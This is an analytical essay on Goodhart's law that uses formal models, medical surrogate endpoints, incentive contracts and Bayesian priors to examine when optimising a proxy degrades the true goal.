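At the start, x = 2 and V = 22. Raising x to 10 raises V to 30. But x and y draw on a shared pool, x + y ≤ 20, which is now used up, so each further unit of x removes a unit of y and lowers V by 1. When x reaches 18, V is back to 22. At the proxy's maximum, where x = 20 and y = 0, V is 20, which is 2 lower than at the start.

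Small changes to the example would have changed the outcome. If the pool had held only 12 units, it would have been empty at the start, and V would have fallen steadily from 22 to 12. With an unlimited pool, V would have risen forever. If the goal had been 2x + y, trading y for x would have been worthwhile to the end. The commenter concluded that knowing about Goodhart's law isn't enough to work out when to stop, even for someone who also knows that the goal is a sum and that the proxy leaves out exactly one thing.

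Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this kind of example into a general model. The model describes a person giving a robot an incomplete objective, but the mathematics is the same whoever does the maximising. A state of the world is a list of features, and the goal increases with every one of them. Each feature has a minimum value, and increasing any feature uses some of a fixed supply of resources. The proxy increases with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest.

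They prove that if maximisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the proxy's maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state like this "may not even be suboptimal". If the goal is x + 2y, and the features x and y can't be negative or add up to more than 5, the best state is x = 0 and y = 5. Maximising the proxy U = y leads to that same state, even though it drives x to its minimum.

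Their example of the harmful case is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

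Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can go below zero. The goal starts at 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality together, the goal climbs to 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when the two features in the proxy are about 7.07 and the others are zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, the goal also rises, levels off and falls, and it ends below its starting value whichever two features the proxy includes.

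Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as anyone cares to name. The central condition is compactness. Pick any value of the goal, and consider all the states that are affordable and reach at least that value. The set must include its own boundary, and it must not stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, someone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually find that the state has become either unaffordable or worse than the chosen value. (The minimums don't count when checking this.)

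Compactness guarantees that the proxy has a highest value within that set. From the state where it reaches that value, someone can reduce an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, provided the feature isn't already at its minimum. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set, and the goal is below the chosen value. The same is true of any feasible state with a still higher proxy value, including the one where maximisation ends. This works for any chosen value, however low, as long as the omitted feature has a low enough minimum. The converse also holds, since without compactness someone could maximise some incomplete proxy without unlimited losses.

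Diminishing returns are one reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in the goal from a little more of the feature, divided by the additional cost. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, then taking resources from scarce features to add to an abundant one must eventually be a bad bargain. (Their full result also requires that the features contribute separately to both goal and cost, and that the cost of an extra unit never falls below some positive amount.)

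Two further results confirm that the competition causes the damage. If the robot can keep the omitted features exactly as they are, and the proxy reflects the value of the others correctly under those conditions, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal. And if the proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in it improve the goal even when the omitted features suffer, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. This second result is guaranteed only near the starting point, because sensitivities change as resources move.

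### Neth's criticism and his example

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that maximising the proxy minimises the omitted features, but he argues that compactness is the wrong basis for concluding that this is harmful. His example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The goal is V = x + y and the proxy is U = x. Neither feature can be negative, and resources are limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each additional unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before.

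The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, where the goal is about 6.64. Maximising the proxy reduces y to zero, so 2^x = 19 and x ≈ 4.25. The goal is then also about 4.25, which is roughly 2.4 below its maximum.

Whether maximising the proxy lowers the goal's value depends on the starting point. The value falls by about 1.75 from (3, 3), where it is 6, but rises by about 0.25 from (2, 2), where it is 4. The goal, the proxy, the limit and the final state are the same in both cases.

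From (2, 2), there are enough spare resources to raise x to 4 without reducing y, which brings the goal to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a unit then uses up both remaining units of y, and this step causes nearly all the damage. Someone who starts at (3, 3) can also reach x = 4 and y = 2, where the goal is again 6. Stopping there would give them about four-fifths of the available increase in the proxy without lowering the goal.

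Compactness holds in this example, yet a person who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, so Neth considers compactness too weak to explain decline. The theorem guarantees a loss only when the minimums are low enough, and the minimum of zero here is too high. If y could fall to −1, the proxy would reach a maximum of about 4.29, where the goal would be about 3.29, and even a person who starts at (2, 2) would end up worse off.

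Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces x + y with a sigmoid function of x + y, which keeps the states in the same order but limits their values to between 0 and 1. Maximising the proxy from (3, 3) still lowers the goal, from about 0.998 to 0.986. But every feasible state now has a value of at least 0, and those states stretch to infinity once the minimums are ignored, so compactness fails. The common pool example, with V = x + 2y, also fails the condition, because someone can keep giving up x for y forever without making the goal worse. Yet its proxy still lowered the goal from 22 to 20.

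The sigmoid case raises the objection about scale again. A condition for decline shouldn't depend on whether someone writes the goal as V or as an increasing function of V, since that choice doesn't affect which states are better. Neth proves that multiplying the goal by a positive number or adding a constant preserves compactness, but some increasing transformations don't.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state where the goal is at its maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy minimises all the omitted features, so the goal always ends up below its maximum. In Neth's example, the best state has y ≈ 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the person starts.

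Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy must then end with a lower value than the current one. At (3, 3) the condition holds, because the highest value possible with y = 0 is 4.25 and the current value is 6. At (2, 2) it fails, because the current value is only 4. For starting points with x = y, it holds once both are above about 2.12. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the goal does not change whether the condition holds.

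Neth gives the practical example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them. But if its current papers have some significance, and no number of utterly insignificant papers would be as good, then Actual Balance holds and maximising the count will eventually make the department's research worse than it is now.

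Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain, because the earlier theorem shows that the omitted feature will hit its minimum, and the condition is that any such state is worse than the present. It is still useful because it shows that people need to find out whether the proxy omits something whose complete loss would outweigh every gain they could make with the resources this frees. The answer is almost certainly yes for significance in research, but it may well be no for a minor feature, in which case the proxy can be maximised fully without a decline in value.

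The answer also depends on how features combine. Armstrong suggested that people may expect decline because they think human values are fragile, meaning that losing one component ruins the whole. The table applies Neth's limit and the proxy U = x to four goals.

| Goal | Value at (2, 2) | Value at (3, 3) | Value at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, x + y | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Smaller of x and y | 2 | 3 | 0 |
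| Larger of x and y | 2 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Difference, x − y | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the goal is the smaller of the two features, it is fragile in Armstrong's sense, and maximising the proxy destroys all of its value from either starting point. If the goal is the larger of the two, the proxy works perfectly. The sum falls between these cases, and it is the only one of the four goals for which it matters which of these two starting points is used.

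The last row is Armstrong's paired goal, since 2x − (x + y) = x − y. Someone with this goal thinks beauty is bad and is glad to lose it. Likewise, throughout Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if V increases with a feature that the proxy omits, 2U − V must decrease with it. Their assumption that every feature is good therefore excludes all of Armstrong's paired goals. It provides the special knowledge that he said people must have if they expect a decline, namely that the things their proxies leave out are mostly things they want more of.

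Even with that knowledge, the results show only where maximisation ends. Neth notes that they don't show how fast it gets there, and that the maximiser may lack the control needed to minimise everything the proxy omits. A government that pursues GDP can't convert every hour of leisure and every park into output, so it may never reach the point where the losses outweigh the gains.

Competition for resources also contradicts the counting argument's premise that the proxy is independent of the goal outside the observed domain. If that were true, maximizing the proxy would produce an average outcome. In Neth's example, raising x above 3.32 reliably lowers the goal once resources run out. Anyone who predicts harm on these grounds claims to know how the goal and the proxy are related in conditions that nobody has observed. For some other proxy, the same sort of knowledge could be a reason to expect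 the correlation to last.

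## The argument that how a proxy is chosen changes the odds

People usually choose a proxy because they see why it should track their goal, and seldom only because the two have moved together in the past. For example, a landlord who doesn't want a building to burn down installs smoke alarms and treats a quiet alarm as a proxy for the absence of fire. Fires make smoke and the alarm detects smoke, so the landlord has a reason to rely on it even in a new building with no records of past fires or alarms.

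A reason like this changes the odds. In the counting argument, a proxy is drawn from everything that fits the record, but someone with a further reason draws from a smaller set, in which robust proxies should be more common. The commenter under *The reverse Goodhart problem* who put the prior at "virtually 0" accepted this. The remaining dispute is over which reasons count and how often people have one.

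### A repair in three steps

Another commenter under the same post tried to "repair Goodhart's law" by building reasons into it. The repaired argument has three premises:

1. Two quantities are uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be correlated.
2. A powerful optimiser that maximises U will, by default, go far outside the observed domain.
3. A correlation inside the observed domain is not in itself a good reason to expect one far outside it.

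So by default the correlation breaks. This is much weaker than saying it breaks "with probability 1", because the conclusion doesn't apply when someone can give a good reason to expect the correlation to hold. It is also compatible with ordinary induction, since the third premise only concerns conditions very different from past ones.

The commenter says the first premise holds "by statistics", but no statistical theorem establishes it. Two series that both grow over time will be correlated whatever they measure. However, the argument needs only the weaker premise that someone who knows nothing about how two quantities are related in new conditions has no reason to expect a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

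The commenter's main example of the default is GDP and human flourishing. The commenter thinks the only real reason to expect them to stay correlated is that they have been correlated so far. But richer countries can pay for clean water and hospitals, which make people's lives better, and this seems like a reason to expect a correlation even without any statistics. That reason only holds over a limited range, since a country with fifty times the GDP of any on record would have little use for fifty times as much clean water.

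### Four kinds of good reason

The commenter doesn't say what counts as a good reason, but the comment's other examples suggest three kinds: a shared component, a law of nature and a mathematical bound. People probably rely most often on a fourth kind, a causal path.

The commenter sees GDP's presence in Armstrong's paired goal, "twice GDP minus human flourishing", as a very good reason to expect GDP to stay correlated with that goal. If flourishing has no relation to GDP outside the observed domain, each extra unit of GDP raises the goal by two units on average. But if flourishing rose by three units for each extra unit of GDP, the goal would fall by one.

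Less contrived goals also share components with their proxies. A company's profit is the sum of its branches' profits, so one branch's profit is a natural proxy for the whole. To rely on it, the owner has to know that the company's profit (V) includes the branch's profit (U) and that the rest of V won't fall by more than U rises. If the branch gains £100,000 by taking customers from other branches, and those branches lose £150,000, the company is £50,000 worse off.

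GDP and its logarithm are a safer pair, since log GDP depends on nothing except GDP and always rises with it.

**A law of nature.** The commenter's example is an object's mass and the number of protons and neutrons in it. An atom of ordinary hydrogen has only about 0.9 per cent more mass per proton or neutron than an atom of iron-56, and other stable atoms fall between the two. Increasing an object's mass by adding ordinary matter therefore increases its number of protons and neutrons almost in proportion.

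The second premise of the repair fails here. A physical law holds over a far wider range than regularities about human-sized objects and events, so even quite powerful optimisation can stay inside it. A powerful enough optimiser could still break the correlation by making a black hole. The commenter considers some other links unbreakable, such as the one between inertial mass (resistance to acceleration) and gravitational mass. This kind of reason applies only when V is a quantity that physical laws cover, and few human goals are.

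A proxy can be a mathematical lower bound on the goal. For example, average welfare can't be lower than the welfare of the worst-off person, so if the worst-off person's welfare (the proxy, U) rises without limit, average welfare (the goal, V) must too. This requires only that V never falls below U.

However, the bound doesn't guarantee any increase in V until U passes V's present value. Suppose five people have welfare levels of 1, 5, 6, 8 and 10, for an average of 6. A government that brings everyone to 4 quadruples the welfare of the worst-off person but lowers the average by a third. The average is guaranteed to be higher than it was only once the worst-off person is above 6, and limited resources may prevent that from ever happening. The commenter claimed only that the bound gives a reason "to at least question" the default, and called for a closer look at the particular case.

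The direction of the causal path between a proxy and its goal matters. Fire causes smoke, which sets off the alarm, so the landlord can make the alarm go off less often by removing a faulty heater, which prevents fires, or by removing the battery, which doesn't. When the goal causes the proxy, as here, improving the proxy is useful only when the method works by improving the goal. The method matters less when the proxy causes the goal, provided it does no harm of its own.

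When a third factor causes both the proxy and the goal, raising the proxy may do nothing for the goal. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of students who sit at the front of a classroom and typically get better grades. If motivation explains both where students sit and how well they do, a teacher who moves the weakest students to the front will probably just destroy the correlation without improving their grades. Paying for attendance can fail in a different way, because students who would otherwise skip class may come and sleep.

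Manheim recommends writing down a theory of change, an account of the steps by which the measured activity is supposed to produce the result. This doesn't require measuring V, but it does require knowing what causes V. He warns that finding this out is often complex. Without a clear causal model, adding more measurements, such as a basketball player's experience and athleticism as well as height, is only a partial solution.

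### The largest and smallest of five variables

Armstrong's example of a good reason was a goal equal to the largest of a set of variables, which he expected to correlate with most simple proxies. We can check this with five independent variables, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

The correlation between one of n such variables and the largest is √(3/(n(n + 2))). With five variables it is √(3/35), or about 0.29. The correlation between one variable and the smallest is also about 0.29, because replacing every x with 1 − x turns the largest into the smallest without changing the correlation.

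The table shows what happens when someone maximises each of four simple proxies and leaves any variable that proxy omits to chance. At the start, the largest variable has an expected value of 0.83 and the smallest has an expected value of 0.17.

| Proxy | Correlation with the largest, and with the smallest | Expected largest afterwards | Expected smallest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.29 | 1 | 0.20 |
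| Sum of all five | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −x₁ | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0 |

Maximising x₁ gives the best possible result if the goal is the largest variable, but barely helps if the goal is the smallest. If x₁ could rise to 10, the largest would be 10 and the expected smallest would still be 0.20. More data on the size of the correlation would not reveal this difference, because x₁ is equally correlated with both goals. The proxy x₁ − x₂ is uncorrelated with either goal, but maximising it gives the best possible result when the goal is the largest variable and a very bad one when the goal is the smallest.

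Whether Armstrong is right about "most" simple formulas depends on which formulas count as simple. A weighted sum of the five variables is positively correlated with the largest of them only if its weights add up to more than zero. If minus signs are as common as plus signs, only half of these sums meet that condition.

But his remark becomes stronger when the proxy has a record of correlating with the goal. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of the variables, chosen because it has correlated positively with the goal. At least one weight must then be positive. If the goal is the largest variable, maximising the proxy raises the positively weighted variable to 1 and so achieves the goal completely. If the goal is the smallest variable, another weight could still be negative, and maximising the proxy would then lower that variable, and the goal, to 0.

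So people need to know which simple relation V has to U, not just that the relation is simple, since taking the smallest of five variables is as simple as taking the largest.

### When both causal links are real

Even someone who has correctly identified a causal path can be wrong about its effect, because A can raise B, and B can raise C, without A raising C.

This reasoning can easily fail for correlations. Manheim points out that high school grades correlate with success at college, but a student who gets higher grades by taking easier classes won't do better at college as a result. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.28. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the first two correlations add up to more than 1.

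Causal effects are not always transitive either. Medical researchers often use a surrogate end point, such as tumour size, in place of the true end point, such as how long the patient lives. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, show that a treatment can have a positive effect on a surrogate, and the surrogate a positive effect on the true end point, yet the treatment can have a negative effect on the true end point. They call this the surrogate paradox, and it can occur with surrogates that meet any of three standard definitions.

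A made-up drug shows how. It raises a surrogate score, and it affects survival only through that score. The patients are of two equally common types, which doctors can't tell apart:

- In one type, the drug raises the score by 1 point, and each point adds 3 months of life.
- In the other type, the drug raises the score by 5 points, and each point removes 1 month.

Patients of one type gain 3 months from the drug and patients of the other type lose 5, so the average patient loses 1 month. The drug raises the score by 3 points on average, and a one-point rise adds 1 month on average. Multiplying these averages wrongly gives a gain of 3 months, because the drug raises the score most in the patients whom a higher score harms.

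Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to confounders, unobserved factors that influence both the surrogate and the true end point. Here the confounder is the patient's type. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signs of the two links are not enough to predict the sign of the treatment's effect. They propose stricter definitions, called consistent and strictly consistent surrogates, to rule the paradox out.

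A treatment may also affect the true end point directly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* contrasts two kinds of toxicity in cancer treatment. If the risk of a lethal side effect is unrelated to the surrogate, a bigger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a bigger improvement in survival. If the risk grows in proportion to the benefit gained through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not help patients. For example, if each point on a surrogate score adds 2 months of survival through the intended path and removes 2 months through toxicity, raising the score from 10 to 50 doesn't change survival.

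The best-known real case involves ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that gained approval after it reduced these arrhythmias, which were positively associated with cardiac deaths. Follow-up trials then linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. People who used arrhythmias as a proxy had a plausible reason as well as a correlation, but they didn't know all of the drug's other effects.

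### What actions do to the proxy and the goal

With both the landlord's battery and the heart drug, the proxy had a real connection to the goal, but the action that improved the proxy didn't improve the goal. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied this problem in employment contracts that pay workers according to something other than the employer's real objective. He found that the value of a performance measure depends on whether the worker's actions affect the measure most when they also affect the objective most.

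Suppose an employer wants long-run profit, V, and pays a salesperson according to revenue, U. On half the days, customers need advice, and an hour of extra work adds 3 to profit and 1 to revenue. On the other days, customers respond to discounts, and an hour of extra work adds 1 to profit and 3 to revenue. The salesperson can tell which kind of day it is, but the employer can't. Each extra hour is more tiring than the last, and the salesperson's disutility from working h extra hours is h²/2.

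Ideally, the salesperson would work 3 extra hours on advice days and 1 on discount days. Profit minus the cost of the work would then average 2.5 a day. Paying for revenue encourages more work on discount days than on advice days. At the best rate of pay, 0.6 per unit of revenue, the salesperson works 0.6 extra hours on advice days and 1.8 on discount days, and the average falls to 0.9, which is 36 per cent of the ideal.

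Now suppose that the time of year also adds the same random amount to profit and revenue, with a standard deviation of 20. Their correlation is then about 0.99. But the salesperson can't change the seasons, so the incentives don't change and the proxy still achieves 36 per cent. If discounting instead reduced profit by 1 for each hour, the best rate of pay for revenue would be zero, though the correlation would still be above 0.9 at any modest rate.

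A talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, makes a similar argument based on feedback. Its example is the Watt governor, which regulated steam engines with a pair of spinning weights. The weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve when the engine speeds up, then drop and reopen it when the engine slows down, so the supply of steam adjusts to match demand.

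Someone who optimises a proxy also uses feedback. They try a change, check the proxy and keep the change if the proxy improves. According to the talk, this stops being useful when changes that improve the proxy no longer improve the goal. The speaker thinks the relevant question for analysing Goodhart effects is whether the two improve together in this way, rather than whether they are correlated.

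The governor also shows how uninformative a correlation can be. A very good governor keeps the engine's speed almost constant by moving the valve a great deal as the load changes. An observer would find hardly any correlation between the valve's position and the engine's speed, although the valve controls the speed.

Someone choosing a proxy needs a good reason to expect it to track the goal under the methods people will use to raise it. The same proxy may be robust under one method and useless under another, and nobody can determine which from data gathered before anyone was trying to raise it.

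### Formulations that withstand heavy optimisation

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks some proxies can remain reliable under any amount of optimization. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he rejects the common intuition that everything is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law is therefore unavoidable.

His example is an electronic device that must not leak its internal signals by radio. The designers make sure that its radio emissions have zero correlation with those signals, but an adversary later recovers information from the emissions using more complicated statistics that correlation doesn't capture.

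A device's output can reveal information about an internal signal even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device emits the signal's square. The correlation between the signal and the output is exactly zero, but an adversary who detects a 0 knows the signal is 0, and one who detects a 1 knows it isn't.

Wentworth's solution is to require zero mutual information between the signal and the emissions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. In the small case it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify the signal. If it were zero, the adversary could learn nothing about the signal from the emissions, whatever analysis they used.

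He calls a formulation like this a "True Name", meaning a mathematical version of a concept that keeps working under heavy optimisation. To find one, he suggests working out what many different instances of the concept share. The test is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

One commenter objected that the mutual information between two physical systems is never exactly zero, and that nobody could confirm it if it were. Wentworth replied in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation". If the proxy U is always within 1 point of the goal V, then maximising U gives a value of V at most 2 points below the best available, because U can be at most 1 point too low for the best outcome and 1 point too high for the chosen one.

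A proxy that is usually accurate can still fail when it is maximised. Suppose a proxy equals the true value, V, on 99 per cent of outcomes and overstates V by 1,000 on the rest. Maximising the proxy will select one of the overstated outcomes if any are available and the differences in V between outcomes are small compared with 1,000.

This answers the objection if the error stays small everywhere, including outside the observed domain. Small errors can also add up. A leak of 0.001 bits is negligible for one message, but at that rate a million messages could leak up to 1,000 bits, more than enough to specify a typical encryption key. The guarantee also covers only radio emissions, so an adversary could still get the information by bribing an engineer.

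Mutual information is a counterexample to the claim that every proxy fails under pressure, but one example is little evidence of how often proxies succeed. Wentworth considers the skill of finding such formulations rare, though he mentions successes that came before the mathematics. Competitive markets and reputation largely solved the problem of getting nail makers to produce good nails long before anyone had a robust theory of either. One-time pads, which encrypt a message with a random key used only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he adds that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to see in advance which parts of an arrangement are essential.

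### Knowing something about a goal that nobody can state

All of these reasons require some knowledge of V, and people use proxies because they can't measure V. For this reason, the commenter who defended "virtually 0" thought Armstrong's example of the largest variable was cheating, like pointing out that V is strongly correlated with any proxy that equals V. Someone else in the discussion remarked that anyone with a good definition of V could "just optimize that directly".

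But many goals are easy to state and hard to measure. A landlord with one thermometer and five rooms can say exactly what "the temperature of the hottest room" means. A researcher can define ten-year survival precisely but must wait ten years to measure it. In such cases, people can know how the proxy relates to the goal without knowing the goal's current value.

Flourishing is harder, because it has no agreed definition. Even so, partial knowledge can be enough to choose a much better proxy. Neth describes proxies that include everything the goal depends on but get the weights wrong. Suppose the true goal is 3x + y, and the features x and y compete for resources under the limit from his earlier example, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The highest achievable value of the goal is about 14.0. Someone who knows only that both features are good, and so maximises x + y, gets about 13.3, while someone who leaves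 out x and maximises y alone gets about 4.2.

Knowing when a proxy is dangerous doesn't require assigning numbers to V. Neth notes that his condition for decline, Actual Balance, requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and that the ranking can be incomplete.

The objection still has some force. With the five variables, the outcome depended on how the parts of the goal combine, which was also the hardest thing to know about it. People disagree about how the parts of flourishing combine. A reason for trusting a proxy can also be wrong, as with the heart drug, or true only up to a point, as with GDP and clean water. People are good at coming up with causal explanations for correlations they have already seen, so an explanation proposed before looking at the data deserves more trust than one proposed afterwards.

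## What a prior over proxies implies once a correlation has been observed

Someone who believes that hardly any proxies are robust may learn that a particular one has long tracked the goal. Bayes' rule determines how much that record should change their mind. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the proxy is robust divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999.

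Suppose an analyst tests each candidate by checking whether it correlates with the goal in one domain, perhaps using an expensive survey that nobody could run routinely. The odds after a pass are the prior odds, multiplied by the chance that a robust proxy passes and divided by the chance that a candidate with no lasting tie to the goal passes. If robust proxies always pass, this simplifies to:

posterior odds = prior odds ÷ pass rate of accidental proxies

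The table covers a million candidate proxies, of which 1 in 10,000 is robust. Each of the others has a 1 in 100 chance of passing in any given domain.

| Domains passed | Robust proxies left | Others left | Probability that a survivor is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 99% |

A pass rate of 1 in 100 is not a demanding standard. With 20 independent observations, it requires a correlation above about 0.52. The result doesn't depend much on robust proxies always passing. If they pass nine times in ten, the probability after three domains is still almost 99 per cent.

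The commenter under *The reverse Goodhart problem* applied "virtually 0" to proxies that already look good, so those proxies have already passed once. If "virtually 0" means 1 in 10,000 after that pass, the prior before it was about 1 in a million. Two more passes would raise the probability to about 50 per cent, and three to 99 per cent.

Each pass multiplies the odds of robustness by 100, so even a prior of 1 in 10²⁰ reaches 50 per cent after ten domains. To keep the probability near zero despite a long record of passes, the commenter would need a far smaller prior or have to claim that passing is hardly any evidence of robustness. The second claim follows from the counting argument's assumption that a proxy's values on observed outcomes are unrelated to its values elsewhere.

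### When the domains are not independent

The multiplication is valid only if passing in one domain doesn't make an accidental proxy more likely to pass in the next. Steele's wedding rings would predict births in any country with similar marriage customs, so checking ten such countries is close to running the same test ten times.

Suppose an accidental proxy that has passed one test has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each later test, because whatever produced the first correlation is often present again. After three passes, the probability that the proxy is robust is then about 4 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

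Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the non-robust candidates pass every available test because some background condition that holds everywhere today keeps them correlated with the goal. The million candidates then include about 1,000 of these and only 100 robust proxies, so the probability that a passing candidate is robust can't rise above about 9 per cent, however many tests the analyst runs under today's conditions. A correlation between GDP and flourishing in 100 countries has the same weakness as evidence about an economy fifty times richer than any of them.

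### The same calculation in medical research

Ioannidis (2005) used this reasoning in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* to estimate how often a statistically significant finding is true. Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that Ioannidis's formula for a single unbiased study amounts to multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of detecting a real relationship divided by the chance of a false alarm.

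In Ioannidis's example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the variants are really linked to it. The study has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real link and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive where there is none, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 12. The probability that the link is real rises from 1 in 10,000 to only 12 in 10,000. If biased analysis or reporting turns 10 per cent of the results that should have been negative into positive ones, the probability rises only to 4.4 in 10,000.

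The low prior has a basis here, because what researchers know about the heritability of schizophrenia suggests roughly how many variants matter. The commenter offered no comparable basis for a prior over proxies.

Repeating a study helps, but the failures have to be counted too. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the calculation to several studies of the same question. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real relationship, at least three positive results in ten studies raise the probability that the relationship is real to just 0.9 per cent. If there is no relationship, ten studies still produce three or more positive results a little over 1 per cent of the time, so this evidence is about as informative as one pass in the table above. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the same results raise the probability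 to 90 per cent.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's proof was partly circular, because his model allowed no study to provide more than modest evidence. A pass-or-fail test of proxies can also understate the evidence. With 20 observations, a correlation above 0.8 occurs by chance only about once in 90,000 times, so recording it only as a pass at the 1 in 100 level discards most of the evidence.

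### A prior of exactly zero

A prior of exactly zero never moves, whatever the tests show. People can adopt such a prior without noticing.

Let θ be the share of domains in which a proxy would pass, and suppose an analyst considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. This seemingly open-minded prior gives zero probability to the proxy never failing (θ = 1), and *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) explains that this probability stays at zero whatever the data. After 1,000 passes in a row, the analyst would give the next test a 99.9 per cent chance of success and still be certain that the proxy fails somewhere.

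The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had worked on the problem with Dorothy Wrinch, fixed this by giving half the prior to θ = 1 and spreading the other half evenly. Under his prior, the probability that the proxy never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n passes (*From Hume to Jaynes*, 2025), which reaches 99 per cent after 98 passes.

If only 1 in 10,000 of the prior is on θ = 1, three passes raise the probability of θ = 1 to 0.04 per cent, and it takes 9,998 passes to reach 50 per cent. The probability rises much more slowly than in the table because the alternatives now include proxies that pass 99 per cent of the time, which are hard to tell from perfect ones. But a proxy that works in 99 per cent of domains is good enough for most purposes. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that almost every proxy fails somewhere than the claim that almost every proxy fails in the next place someone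 uses it.

### Two ways to be indifferent

There are at least two ways to build a neutral prior by assuming nothing about conditions outside the observed domain, and they give different answers.

An analyst could assume that the proxy U carries no information about the goal V in the new conditions. If the two are independent, their correlation is 0. The analyst could instead assume that U carries no information about the error W. The goal is V = U + W, so if U and W are independent and have the same variance, V has twice the variance of U. The correlation between U and V is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. (If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the proxy, the correlation is about 0.32.)

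Assuming that the proxy U is independent of either the goal V or the error W implies a specific relationship between U and the other. If U and V are independent, W must fall by one unit on average for each unit that U rises. If U and W are independent, V must rise by one unit on average for each unit that U rises. U can't be independent of both V and W unless it never varies.

The two sides of the dispute represent ignorance with different priors. In the counting argument, the proxy is independent of the goal. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers a prior that gives any error function W the same probability as its opposite, −W. The possible errors cancel out, so the expected value of the goal equals the proxy, however far someone optimizes it.

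I don't think either assumption should be the default. The first is reasonable for a series of random numbers that happened to match the goal, and the second for a company's profit and one branch's profit, if the other branches' results don't depend on that branch. We choose between them using what we know about the proxy, so we aren't indifferent.

Bertrand's paradox, the puzzle about the length of a random chord, has the same structure. Each of its three standard answers comes from applying indifference to a different feature of the chord. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer between 0 and 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference.

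The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought symmetry could single out one answer. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so he required an answer that doesn't depend on them. Independence from orientation and size limits the answer to (1/2)^q for some positive q. Adding independence from position gives q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the results agreed with his solution.

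Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, found that Jaynes' mathematics already assumes that the chords are made by throwing straws. A long straw thrown across two overlapping circles makes a chord in each, and Jaynes used this to define how moving the circle changes a chord. Other ways of producing chords give the position requirement a different mathematical form. Drory derived all three standard answers from the same symmetries.

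*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference by arguing that the puzzle has a unique solution if the question is unambiguous and the principle is applied to the actual source of randomness. That defence also requires knowing how someone draws the chord. Applying the principle to a proxy would similarly require knowing how someone chose it and what connects it to the goal.

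### Smoothness priors

A smoothness prior gives more probability to errors that change gradually as circumstances change. If the error is small in one economy, it is probably small in a slightly richer one.

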